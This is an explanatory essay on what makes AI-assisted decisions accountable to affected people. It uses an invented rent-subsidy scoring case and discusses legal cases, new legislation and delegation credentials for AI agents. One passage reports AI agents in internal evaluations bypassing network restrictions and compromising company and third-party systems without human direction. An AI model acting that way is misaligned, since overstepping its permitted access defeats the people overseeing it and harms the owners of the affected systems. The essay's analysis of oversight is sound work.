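# What makes an AI-assisted decision accountable to the people it affects

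## What does it mean to be accountable to the people a decision affects?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or medical treatment, and whose account to close. The system's output may itself be the decision, or a member of staff may read a score or recommendation before deciding. The term "AI-assisted decision" covers both, as long as the output was a real factor in what happened to the person. A "solely automated decision" is one that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. Either way, somebody has exercised power over somebody else. Accountability usually means the arrangements that make those with power explain themselves, and that can impose consequences on them if the explanation is inadequate.

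The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens traces its roots to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. The relationship has since reversed, and authorities now answer to citizens.

In an invented case, a city pays rent subsidies and has 10,000 claims to check. A model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspect claims, and flags the 1,000 claims that score 0.70 or more. An officer looks at each flagged claim and decides whether to stop the subsidy. One woman's claim scores 0.78, and the officer stops her subsidy. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support the decision. Whoever built or supplied the model is the developer. The claimant is the affected person, because the decision changed her income.

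The claimant may want to know why her claim scored 0.78 or what the officer looked at besides the score, or she may just want the money back before her rent is due. She could write to the officer, the head of the housing department, the developer, a city councillor, a newspaper, a court, or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies). Any of them might listen, but far fewer have a right to an answer from the city, and fewer still could do anything about a bad answer.

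### Actor, forum and consequence

Much of the research on algorithms and accountability borrows a model that Bovens built to study the institutions of the European Union. In this model, accountability is a relationship between an actor, which can be a single official or a whole organisation, and a forum, which is the person or body that can demand an account from the actor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its own conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

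In practice, these fall into three stages. In the first, the actor tells the forum what it did, with data on procedures and outcomes and, if something has gone wrong, a justification. Suppose the claimant complains to an ombudsman. The city would have to explain how the model scored her claim, what the officer did with the score and why that justified stopping the money. The account must be obligatory and addressed to this particular ombudsman, so a press release about the city's new checking system would meet neither requirement.

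The ombudsman can then question the city about whether its information is complete and its conduct legitimate. For example, the ombudsman might ask why the threshold is 0.70, when the model would not have flagged this claimant at 0.80. Finally, the ombudsman passes judgment, and consequences may follow. For Bovens, these can include fines, disciplinary measures, civil remedies, a minister's resignation, humiliation in front of television cameras, and a forum's power to block or amend the decision. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can only expose a failure and leave it to a parliament to apply pressure.

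*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same sequence to AI and adds a final step, in which the responsible party updates the system. This step is sensible because a model that misread the claimant's file may misread others next year, and a judgement that corrects only the one claim would not prevent those errors.

The model that produced the 0.78 is not the actor. The phrase "algorithmic accountability" makes this easy to forget because it encourages people to look for accountability inside the algorithm, as if software would be accountable once it was explained well enough. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "grammatical illusion". It argues that accountability exists only between parties, and that the word means little where the people affected have no formal way to demand changes.

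### Neighbouring ideas

In everyday use, "accountability" covers much more than being called to account for one's actions. Mulgan, in *'Accountability'* (2000), treated this as the core sense and complained that writers had stretched the word well beyond it. Bovens later sorted the usages into two groups in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. People who treat accountability as a virtue use the word to praise officials or organisations for behaving well. People who treat it as a mechanism want to know whether a forum can hold the actor to account. Praise for the city's conduct is of little use to a claimant with no subsidy, but she can at least find out whether a forum can hold the city to account.

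Transparency is the idea people most often confuse with accountability. The city could publish the model's code, training data and error rate and still not have to explain to anyone why a particular claim was stopped. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information, but openness alone does not lead to scrutiny by any particular forum. Consulting tenants' groups before switching the model on also falls short of accountability, because the city has taken their views into account but has not yet had to justify anything it did.

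Responsibility concerns who brought an outcome about and whether they were at fault. The responsible party is often, but not always, the accountable one. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an institution may hold someone accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because that party is wealthy, can give an explanation or holds the right position in a hierarchy. Conversely, an engineer whose mistake pushed the claimant's score over the threshold might bear some responsibility for her loss but never appear before a forum.

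Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it arises only when the law recognises a harm and attaches a duty to pay or a penalty to it. Metcalf and colleagues found that American courts often decline to recognise the harms that people suffer from computational systems, so the absence of liability is weak evidence that nobody deserved an explanation. The city could owe the claimant a justification even if its decision broke no law.

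Answerability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to a forum, whether or not consequences can follow. Scholars disagree about how far this is from accountability proper. Bovens agrees with Mulgan that being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever imposes one. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", partly because "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen who cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

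Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, harshly criticizes the whole formulation, arguing that it adds nothing to the classic definition and treats "sanction" as if it could only mean punishment. Lindberg's own definition has an agent, an area in which the agent has discretion, a principal to whom the agent reports, and the principal's rights to an explanation and to sanction the agent. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares the two definitions and points out that the right to sanction is limited. It covers the agent's failure to inform or justify, but not the conduct itself. Kun, by contrast, counts both kinds of sanction and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

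This distinction matters in practice. Suppose the city replies, fully and honestly, that the officer stopped the claim on the score alone and that the score was based on somebody else's income. Under Lindberg's test, the city has now accounted for itself, and anything that makes it repay the money is a separate restraint on power. Under Bovens's test, the city is accountable only if stopping the claim could have consequences. Lindberg keeps the definition strict because, if every pressure on the powerful counts as accountability, researchers can no longer tell which pressure had an effect. But the wider definition is better for someone in the claimant's position, who needs the money as well as an honest admission. When an explanation is all she can get, "answerability" is a good name for what she has.

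### Which forum, and on whose behalf?

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum. Political forums are elected representatives, parties, voters and, increasingly, the media. A councillor, for example, could question the head of housing in public about the 1,000 flagged claims. Legal forums are courts, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because statutes and precedents lay down detailed standards. Administrative forums include ombudsmen, auditors, inspectors and independent supervisory authorities. Professional forums, such as disciplinary tribunals, hold members of an occupation to its code. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation from a diagnostic system may well face such a tribunal, but a housing officer quite possibly belongs to no profession that has one. Social forums are interest groups, charities and associations of clients, such as a tenants'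 union. Bovens doubts that these always amount to accountability in the full sense, because they often lack any power to judge or impose a consequence.

These forums judge by different standards. An auditor might commend the city for cutting improper payments in the same month that a court finds one of the stops unlawful, and both could be right. So a city may answer to many forums without answering to the claimant, depending on whom those forums act for.

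The international relations scholar Robert Keohane distinguishes two kinds of accountability in *Accountability in World Politics* (2006). An organisation is internally accountable when it answers to those who delegated power to it or who supply its money and legitimacy, as a chief executive answers to a board and the board to shareholders. It is externally accountable when it answers to the people its actions affect. The World Bank is internally accountable to the rich states that are its shareholders. Keohane thinks the morally important question is whether it is also accountable to poor farmers in the countries where it lends.

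Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, trace the split to two theories of what makes power legitimate. Under the delegation model, power is legitimate when it was granted by somebody entitled to grant it, and power-holders must answer to whoever granted it. Under the participation model, people ought to have a say in what happens to them, so power-holders must answer to those they affect. World Bank officials, who report to supervisors and ultimately to governments, regard themselves as thoroughly accountable and their critics in campaigning organisations as accountable to nobody, while the critics believe the reverse. Grant and Keohane argue that the two sides disagree because they are using different models.

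A housing director could easily satisfy the delegation model by telling the council that the AI model flagged 1,000 of 10,000 claims, that an officer reviewed every one, and that spending came in under budget. All of this may be true, and the councillors may ask hard questions and get good answers, but none of it concerns the claim that scored 0.78. A bank's board or a platform's shareholders are even further from the customer, since they have a financial interest in the result and little reason to ask about her. Keohane's *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations* (2002) makes the general point that even effective internal accountability does not guarantee external accountability. One of its examples is a campaign against fur sealing that Greenpeace first promoted, which damaged the livelihoods of Indigenous hunters in the Arctic while most of Greenpeace's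 members lived elsewhere.

Unlike the World Bank, the city holds elections, and the claimant may be able to vote in them. Keohane accepts that elections in a liberal democracy can combine internal and external accountability, because the people who confer power also live under it. This works tolerably well for the policy of using a model but badly for a single decision, because voters give one verdict on everything a government has done over several years, and people on rent subsidies are a minority of voters where they can vote at all. For individual decisions, it makes more sense to count voters, along with owners and managers, as people the organisation already answers to, and to keep "external accountability" for what it owes the people outside it whom its decisions affect.

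A harder objection is that almost everyone is affected by almost everything. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anybody who buys gasoline could claim a right to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The objection doesn't apply to the claimant, because the officer's decision was about her and changed her income. Her landlord's case is less clear, because the landlord may now go unpaid but the decision was not about the landlord.

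Bovens's model allows for external accountability, since a forum, such as a court, need not be the body that gave the actor its power. But the model includes no one to oversee the forum, which Metcalf and colleagues think is a serious gap. They propose adding the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum. They argue that when a regulator relies on companies to assess their own systems, the regulator's idea of a good assessment drifts towards the companies' idea. The public therefore needs a way to challenge the forum as well as the actor, and in their account it does so mostly through the courts. With environmental impact assessments, for example, members of the public can already sue over the adequacy of an assessment that an agency has accepted.

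In the rent-subsidy case, an ombudsman might adopt the city's measure of success, such as the share of flagged claims that officers went on to stop. A high share would seem to show that the model works, but it could equally mean that officers stop whatever the model flags. Someone outside the city and the ombudsman's office has to be able to point this out and force a reply.

Claimants face two obstacles. The developer usually controls the documents, and courts, at least in the United States, require a plaintiff to show a particular injury. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after using facial recognition. Williams could sue because the police had injured him personally; a history of bias in the data behind such systems would not have been enough. This requirement fits poorly with how such a model works, because it learns from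 the records of many people in order to score one. The claimant's score of 0.78 depends on how the model treats people who resemble her in the data, but a court will consider only her own injury.

Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, should be members of the forum itself. The claimant would then have the right to question the city, not only to give evidence to an ombudsman. Both proposals improve on a model in which she is only the subject of the file, but neither gives her much leverage if she acts alone. As Keohane wrote in 2002, true accountability requires that outsiders be able to impose costs on insiders. She therefore needs to be able to trigger action by a body that has power over the city.

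### Four conditions and a forum

Discussions of AI-assisted decisions tend to come back to four conditions, and Bovens's model shows what each is for.

| Condition | Definition | Part of the model it supplies | In the rent-subsidy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable authority | An identifiable person or body had the power to make the decision and answers for it | The actor, and the obligation that binds it | The city can name who had the power to stop the claim |
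| Recorded rationale | The deployer stored the grounds for the decision at the time, with the inputs, system version, output and human action | The material for explaining, justifying and answering questions | A file holds the 0.78, the data behind it and the officer's grounds |
| Documented human oversight | Someone inside the deployer checked the AI output, could depart from it, and left evidence of the check | Part of the conduct that the actor must explain | A note shows what the officer examined besides the score |
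| Consequences for error | A wrong decision brings a remedy for the affected person and can bring a sanction on the actor | The consequences | The city restores and repays the subsidy, and may face a penalty |

Attributable authority comes first because a forum can do nothing without someone to question, and that person is hard to find in large organisations, where many people handle a decision. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill: "Responsibility is null and void when nobody knows who is responsible." Lindberg also insists that only someone with real discretion can be held to account, a condition an officer may not meet if managers expect every flagged claim to be stopped. Authority alone is not enough. Keohane notes in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) that the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory is fully authorised to act for the people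 but answers to none of them.

Human oversight fits Bovens's model of accountability least well. It is not a separate element among his seven, because the overseer works for the actor. One could call the officer a sort of forum for the AI model's output, but that would be internal accountability at most, and an AI model cannot owe anyone a justification. When the claimant's complaint reaches an ombudsman, the city has to defend the officer's check along with the rest of its conduct.

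Bovens's word "consequences" covers both remedies and sanctions. A remedy corrects the error for the affected person through reversal, repayment or compensation, while a sanction penalizes the actor. The claimant could get her money back even if no one at the city is penalized, and a regulator could fine the city without any of the money going to her.

All four conditions presuppose a forum with the power to ask questions and to judge. Even the condition about consequences assumes that somebody has established there was an error, and if only the city can establish that, the claimant depends on the city's willingness to find against itself. The forum must also hold its powers in practice, not only on paper. Keohane's example of a forum that did not is the Supreme Soviet. Stalin was nominally its agent, but a member who demanded an account from him "would have had a short life expectancy".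 A more ordinary example is an appeals office that cannot see the file or can only make recommendations.

### The law as it stood in December 2026

Legislation creates many of the forums a claimant might use and determines what they can ask for. Four laws do this in quite different ways, and several of their dates have changed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The existing text stands until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt a new one. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed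 its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and permit solely automated decisions in more circumstances than before, subject to safeguards. Both the EU and UK rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An officer stopped the claimant's subsidy, so whether either set of rules would cover her depends on what that officer actually did, and the city has an obvious interest in describing the officer's part as substantial.

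The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems by their use and applies its fullest set of duties to "high-risk" ones. These include stand-alone systems, meaning ones that are not safety parts of a regulated product, in listed fields such as public benefits, credit and recruitment. The city's model would very probably be on the list, but the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a claimant who lost her subsidy in December 2026 could not yet invoke them. In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing a 2024 AI law that the state had postponed. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one on employment, lending or housing, so having an officer at the end of the process does not by itself exempt a decision.

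## Who made the decision, and who must answer for it?

Before the claimant can challenge the city, she has to know whom to challenge. Attributable authority means that someone had the legal or organisational power to stop her subsidy, and that an outsider can identify that person or body and make them answer for how they used it. An organisation can meet one condition without the other. A letter from "Housing Services" may rest on a sound legal power and still leave her with nobody to question. If the letter names a caseworker, she has somebody to question, but the caseworker may have had no power to do anything except follow the score.

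### How the power to decide reaches an officer

Legislation usually gives a power to an office-holder, such as a minister, a commissioner or a director of housing. A director cannot read every file, so he or she uses a written instrument to delegate the power to other posts, often with limits on the sums or types of case they can decide. The people in those posts may in turn authorise staff to act in their name. A private company has no statute behind its decisions, but a bank's credit policy and staff lending limits work in a similar way.

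Nobody has delegated a power to the city's model, so the officer who reads its score of 0.78 must exercise their own. Australian government guidance on AI in official decisions advises agencies to keep the agency or the relevant decision-maker responsible, and to consider how the system will fit both the decision-maker's discretion and the law that confers it. The guidance also covers matters that the decision-maker must consider by law. If hardship is one of those matters and the model has no data on it, an officer who simply adopts the score has not exercised the power as the law requires.

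Somebody also chose 0.70 as the threshold. If a manager told officers to stop every flagged claim unless the claimant objected, that manager made most of the decision about the claimant's rent before anyone opened her file. An honest answer to her question would name both the manager and the officer.

### The letter the officer had not read

A computer can also produce something that looks like a decision when no official has made one. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a computer-generated letter of this kind. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Office to cancel all the interest. The law gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to the office of Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano,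 a tax officer, was authorised to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He thought an internal policy prevented him from cancelling more than A$75,000, but his authorisation had no monetary limit.

Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano then entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated a letter bearing the Deputy Commissioner's name. In it, the Office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time.

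The Office went on considering his request as if it had not issued the letter. In May 2015 it refused most of the request and asked for another A$344,604.90, and in August it told him it had issued the letter in error. A year after the first refusal, it agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the Office had already made its decision in December 2014 and could not make it again.

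Two of the three judges, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, disagreed. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the Office had made no decision. The judges recognised that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but they thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often, and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter.

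Justice Kerr dissented, writing that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static." Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and the statute on business names let a computer program make decisions that counted as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the public would take the outward act for a decision. Celantano's letter passed this test because he had both the job and the authority, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without checking, although it has come back with a mistake in it. He thought it would upend administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had really been thinking, and he doubted that the problem would stay rare.

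The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) thought the case raised doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated processes.

The majority's ruling settles only whether anyone had exercised one particular statutory power, not whether a court can review an automated outcome. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every issue. Even so, their test is awkward for people outside the agency. If the city's system had sent a letter stopping the claimant's subsidy before any officer had formed a view, she could argue that nobody had decided anything and that the city must keep paying. But if the letter had confirmed her subsidy, the city could use the same argument to take the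 money back. In both cases the result would depend on what an official had been thinking, and the city would hold nearly all the evidence of that.

Kerr's test is fairer to someone who can see only the letter. It would hold agencies to some of their mistakes, though they would have other ways to correct them. For example, the Deputy Commissioner could have argued that Celantano had made a decision but that it was invalid, and chose not to.

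### Why nobody ends up answering

In Pintarich's case, everyone knew who had typed in the details, but a trained model involves many more people. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The claimant's 0.78 might depend on a tax agency that supplied the income data, engineers who trained the model, a purchasing team that accepted the test results, the manager who set the threshold and the officer who stopped the payment. Each could truthfully say that their part would have done no harm without the others.

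The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it among four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers for machine learning. The starting point is that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault. When many people contribute to a system, it is unclear who caused the harm. When developers treat bugs as inevitable, it is unclear whether anyone was at fault. A third barrier arises when people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. The last is that software companies own their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for them. These excuses combine easily. The officer says the system flagged the claim, while the developer says no model is perfect and points to a clause in the contract.

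Andreas Matthias went further in a 2004 paper on the "responsibility gap", arguing that there may be nobody who deserves the blame for what a learning machine does, even after an investigator has traced every contribution, because its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour and its operators cannot fully control it. This argument has some force about moral blame but much less about accountability. The city chose to let a model influence who gets help with the rent, although it could not foresee the model's individual errors. It can explain and defend that choice, or fail to, without having foreseen that this claimant would score 0.78. Constantino (2025) adds in *Accountable AI* that AI systems cannot legally be held accountable, so a developer or deployer who describes one as fully autonomous is shifting responsibility to something that cannot bear it.

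The city and the developer can each blame the other. The city can say that it bought the model and cannot see how it works, and the developer can say that it only supplies scores and the city makes the decisions. Both statements may be true, which makes this excuse difficult to answer. Constantino argues that the EU AI Act requires the developer to build a system that people can oversee and the deployer to oversee it. Some lawyers think the Act's main article on human oversight binds only developers, and Constantino concedes that it is not yet clear how the duties will apply in practice.

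### Blaming the nearest human

One response to this is to require a named person to answer for the decision, but that can put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A housing officer could easily end up in this position. If a newspaper reported that the city had wrongly stopped hundreds of subsidies, the city could say its officers had failed to follow procedure and leave the model and the threshold unchanged.

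The officer may also have lacked the information to decide better. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds that a sound decision needs and those available to the person who authorises it. The gap can open even when nobody is careless, because caveats drop out as an analysis passes from one person or system to the next. Suppose the developer's manual warns that scores are unreliable for people with irregular earnings. The purchasing team's summary gives only the overall accuracy, and the officer's screen shows only "0.78, high risk", so the officer can't take the warning into account. Hill writes about executives and offers a theory without data, but the same gap could easily affect a housing officer.

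Elish's objection is a good reason to choose carefully whom to name, but naming nobody would bring back the problem of many hands. Whoever answers for a decision needs the authority to make it, the information to judge it and the power to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds independence and time. It also calls for evidence that somebody has used the power to stop a system or tested that power under independent observation. The paper is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but it puts the same questions to any organisation that uses these systems in its own decisions. It argues that the named person should be senior enough for the name to mean something. Naming someone is meant to keep decisions from disappearing into committees, and the paper does not want one person to carry the failure of a whole institution.

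On this approach, the officer answers for how they handled the file, but only to the extent that they could see the evidence and keep paying the subsidy. The manager answers for the threshold and for any instruction to follow it. The city answers to the claimant for all of it, and she shouldn't have to wait for an explanation while its staff work out how to divide the blame.

### What courts and legislatures have done about the excuses

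In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the excuse that another company in the supply chain made the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

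SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied if a score counted as a decision and affected the person significantly enough. The CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

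The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank could not give her one because it generally lacked that information. Under the ruling, the organisation that knows how the score works must explain it. The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the judgment, the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

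The judgment depends heavily on how lenders behave. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. The CJEU did not say how strong that influence has to be. If the city's officers stopped 970 of the 1,000 flagged claims, that would look like "almost all cases", even though careful officers working with a good model could produce the same figure. A court would learn more from how officers handled the claims where the file contradicted the score. The developer's position is also uncertain. SCHUFA produced scores on its own account and sent them to separate companies, whereas a supplier that runs a model on the city's instructions could argue that the city is responsible for both producing the scores and acting on them.

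*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later said that this was not allowed. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, singles out this passage as key. The tribunal member found that the airline had not taken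 reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

Moffatt and Pintarich both relied on a machine's mistake, but only Moffatt won, because their legal claims were different. Moffatt had only to show that the airline had carelessly given out wrong information. Pintarich had to show that someone had exercised a statutory power, though nobody denied that the Taxation Office had sent his letter. He tried to add arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter during the appeal, but the judges refused because the Office might have brought different evidence at trial. Moffatt's case is therefore good support for making organisations answer for what their software tells people, although a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. It is weaker support for treating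 the software's output as an official decision.

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). It does not make anyone liable, and GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces a subsection that preserves every other defence. Defendants may still dispute causation, claim that they could not have foreseen the harm, or offer evidence that another person or company was more at fault, so a company that deployed an AI system can still blame its developer.

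Colorado's new law allows both the developer and the deployer of an AI tool to be held liable for unlawful discrimination. Under section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the court decides each one's share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.

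Suppose a Colorado court awarded a tenant $10,000 and found the landlord 70 per cent at fault and the developer of the landlord's screening tool 30 per cent. The landlord would owe $7,000 and the developer $3,000. The section creates no new joint and several liability, which would let the tenant collect the whole sum from either party. If the developer went bankrupt, the tenant would bear the loss unless existing Colorado law provided for joint and several liability.

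The Colorado section also voids any agreement between the developer and the deployer that indemnifies either company for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could make its customers cover any damages a court awarded against it, and would have less reason to fix a discriminatory model. The ban does not protect a deployer that used the tool in a way the developer never intended, as long as the developer had met its duty to supply documentation. Both companies may still take out insurance.

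Under a separate provision, which covers much more than discrimination, using automated technology in a consequential decision is no defence to a breach of any state or federal obligation. The rent-subsidy claimant might need that provision, because a score based on somebody else's income is an error but not necessarily discrimination. But Colorado's law gives individuals no new right to sue and leaves enforcement of its notice and review duties to the attorney general. It defines a deployer as a person "doing business" in the state, so a city might argue that it is not one. It also excludes certain technologies used for fraud prevention, and a city that scores claims by how suspect they look would probably try to use that exclusion.

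### When an AI agent acts for someone

So far the model has only produced a score, but an AI agent can carry out a task in several steps and operate other systems. The city might set one up to fetch a claimant's earnings from a tax database, compare them with her claim and instruct the payment system to stop her payments. That instruction would come from software, and someone has to be able to find out on whose authority the agent acted.

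To make this possible, the city could issue the agent with a digital credential that identifies the agent, its version, the organisation running it and the official on whose behalf it acts. The credential would also state what the agent was allowed to do. For instance, it might let the agent suspend a payment for 14 days but not end a subsidy. It would expire on a set date, and a named official could revoke it sooner. Each time the agent made a request, the payment system would verify the credential's signature, confirm that the credential covered the request and had not expired, and check with the issuing service that nobody had revoked it. If any check failed, the system would reject the request. An agent that passed work to a second agent could give it no more power than it had itself, and the record would still lead back to the official.

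Much of the necessary technology already exists. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that many websites use for sign-in and for granting apps limited access to an account. The extension would add credentials for agents, so that a service can tell whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

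A valid credential shows that somebody with access to the system granted the permission, but whether that person had the legal power to delegate the decision still depends on the statute and the written instrument. Celantano's case also shows that officials can be wrong about the limits of their own authority.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that expiry dates matter because an agent may still be following an instruction after the official who issued it has left the job. They want a named person to answer for these standing instructions as well as for individual decisions. Standing instructions are also hard to reconcile with the majority's test in *Pintarich*. If a manager tells an agent in January to suspend every claim of a certain kind, and the agent suspends a woman's subsidy in June, the manager has reached a conclusion about the category but no one has reached one about her claim.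 A legislature can provide that the program's decision counts as the agency's, as Australia did for business names, so that she would know who must answer for it even though no one had considered her case.

Written limits also do little unless other systems enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI was clearly answerable for the agents because it was running them, but this did not help anyone stop them sooner.

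### What an outsider should ask for

An ombudsman, a court or the claimant's adviser can test the city's account of who made the decision by asking for five kinds of evidence. If parts of the supplier contract are confidential, a forum with the power to demand documents will obtain more evidence than the claimant would alone.

| Evidence | What it should establish | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
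| Legal power | The law that lets the city stop a subsidy, and the conditions it sets | The city cites its policy on using the model but no power to stop payments |
| Instrument of delegation | The officer or agent held that power on the day, and within what limits | Staff know the limits only from internal guidance |
| Named role | Who stopped the claim, who set the threshold and who answers for the service | The name on the letter belongs to someone who had no part in the decision |
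| Supplier contract | Who may change the model, who must explain a score and who pays for errors | The city has agreed not to disclose what it would need to explain a score |
| Proof of power to refuse | People in that role have gone against the score, and the city let the result stand | Nobody has ever done so, or each refusal needed a manager's approval |

The last of these is the hardest to fake and the easiest to misread. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer an honest statement that nobody has yet stopped anything to a description of a process, and they warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A low number of refusals might mean that the model is usually right. The claimant's adviser needs to know whether an officer could have let the claimant's subsidy continue without asking anyone. If officers had done that with 60 of the 1,000 flagged claims and had not been penalised,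 the officer in her case could very probably have refused to follow the score too. If every departure from the score needed a manager's signature, the manager held the power to refuse and should be answering the claimant's questions.

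## What has to be recorded?

If the claimant's adviser asks how often officers have gone against the score, the city can answer only if somebody kept count. Most of an ombudsman's questions also depend on what the city recorded, because by the time they arrive, the officer has probably dealt with several hundred other claims and remembers nothing about this one. The city then has to rely on the decision record, meaning whatever it stored at the time.

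*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that organisations should keep records at every stage of the decision-making process, from the first plan for a system to the investigation of its mistakes, so that someone else can judge whether the process was lawful and worked as intended. The paper calls this "reviewability". The idea comes from English administrative law, where a court generally examines how an official reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A judge can check this without understanding the inside of a model, by looking at which factors its designers chose, what data it learned from, what information the city entered about the claimant and what the officer did with the score.

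Cobbe and colleagues think research has focused too much on explaining models, when problems often start elsewhere, perhaps in the system's purpose or in an assumption nobody questioned. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible don't think to write something down.

### From the purchase to the complaint

The framework has four stages, beginning with commissioning. The city should keep the papers that show why it wanted a model, what the model was supposed to do and what it replaced. If committee minutes show that the aim was to save a fixed sum, the 0.70 threshold may have been chosen to meet that target. The city should also keep any impact assessment, noting who carried it out and what changed as a result. It should keep the supplier contract too, including the tests the model had to pass and the city's rights to audit the supplier. Cobbe and colleagues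 mention a real Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property.

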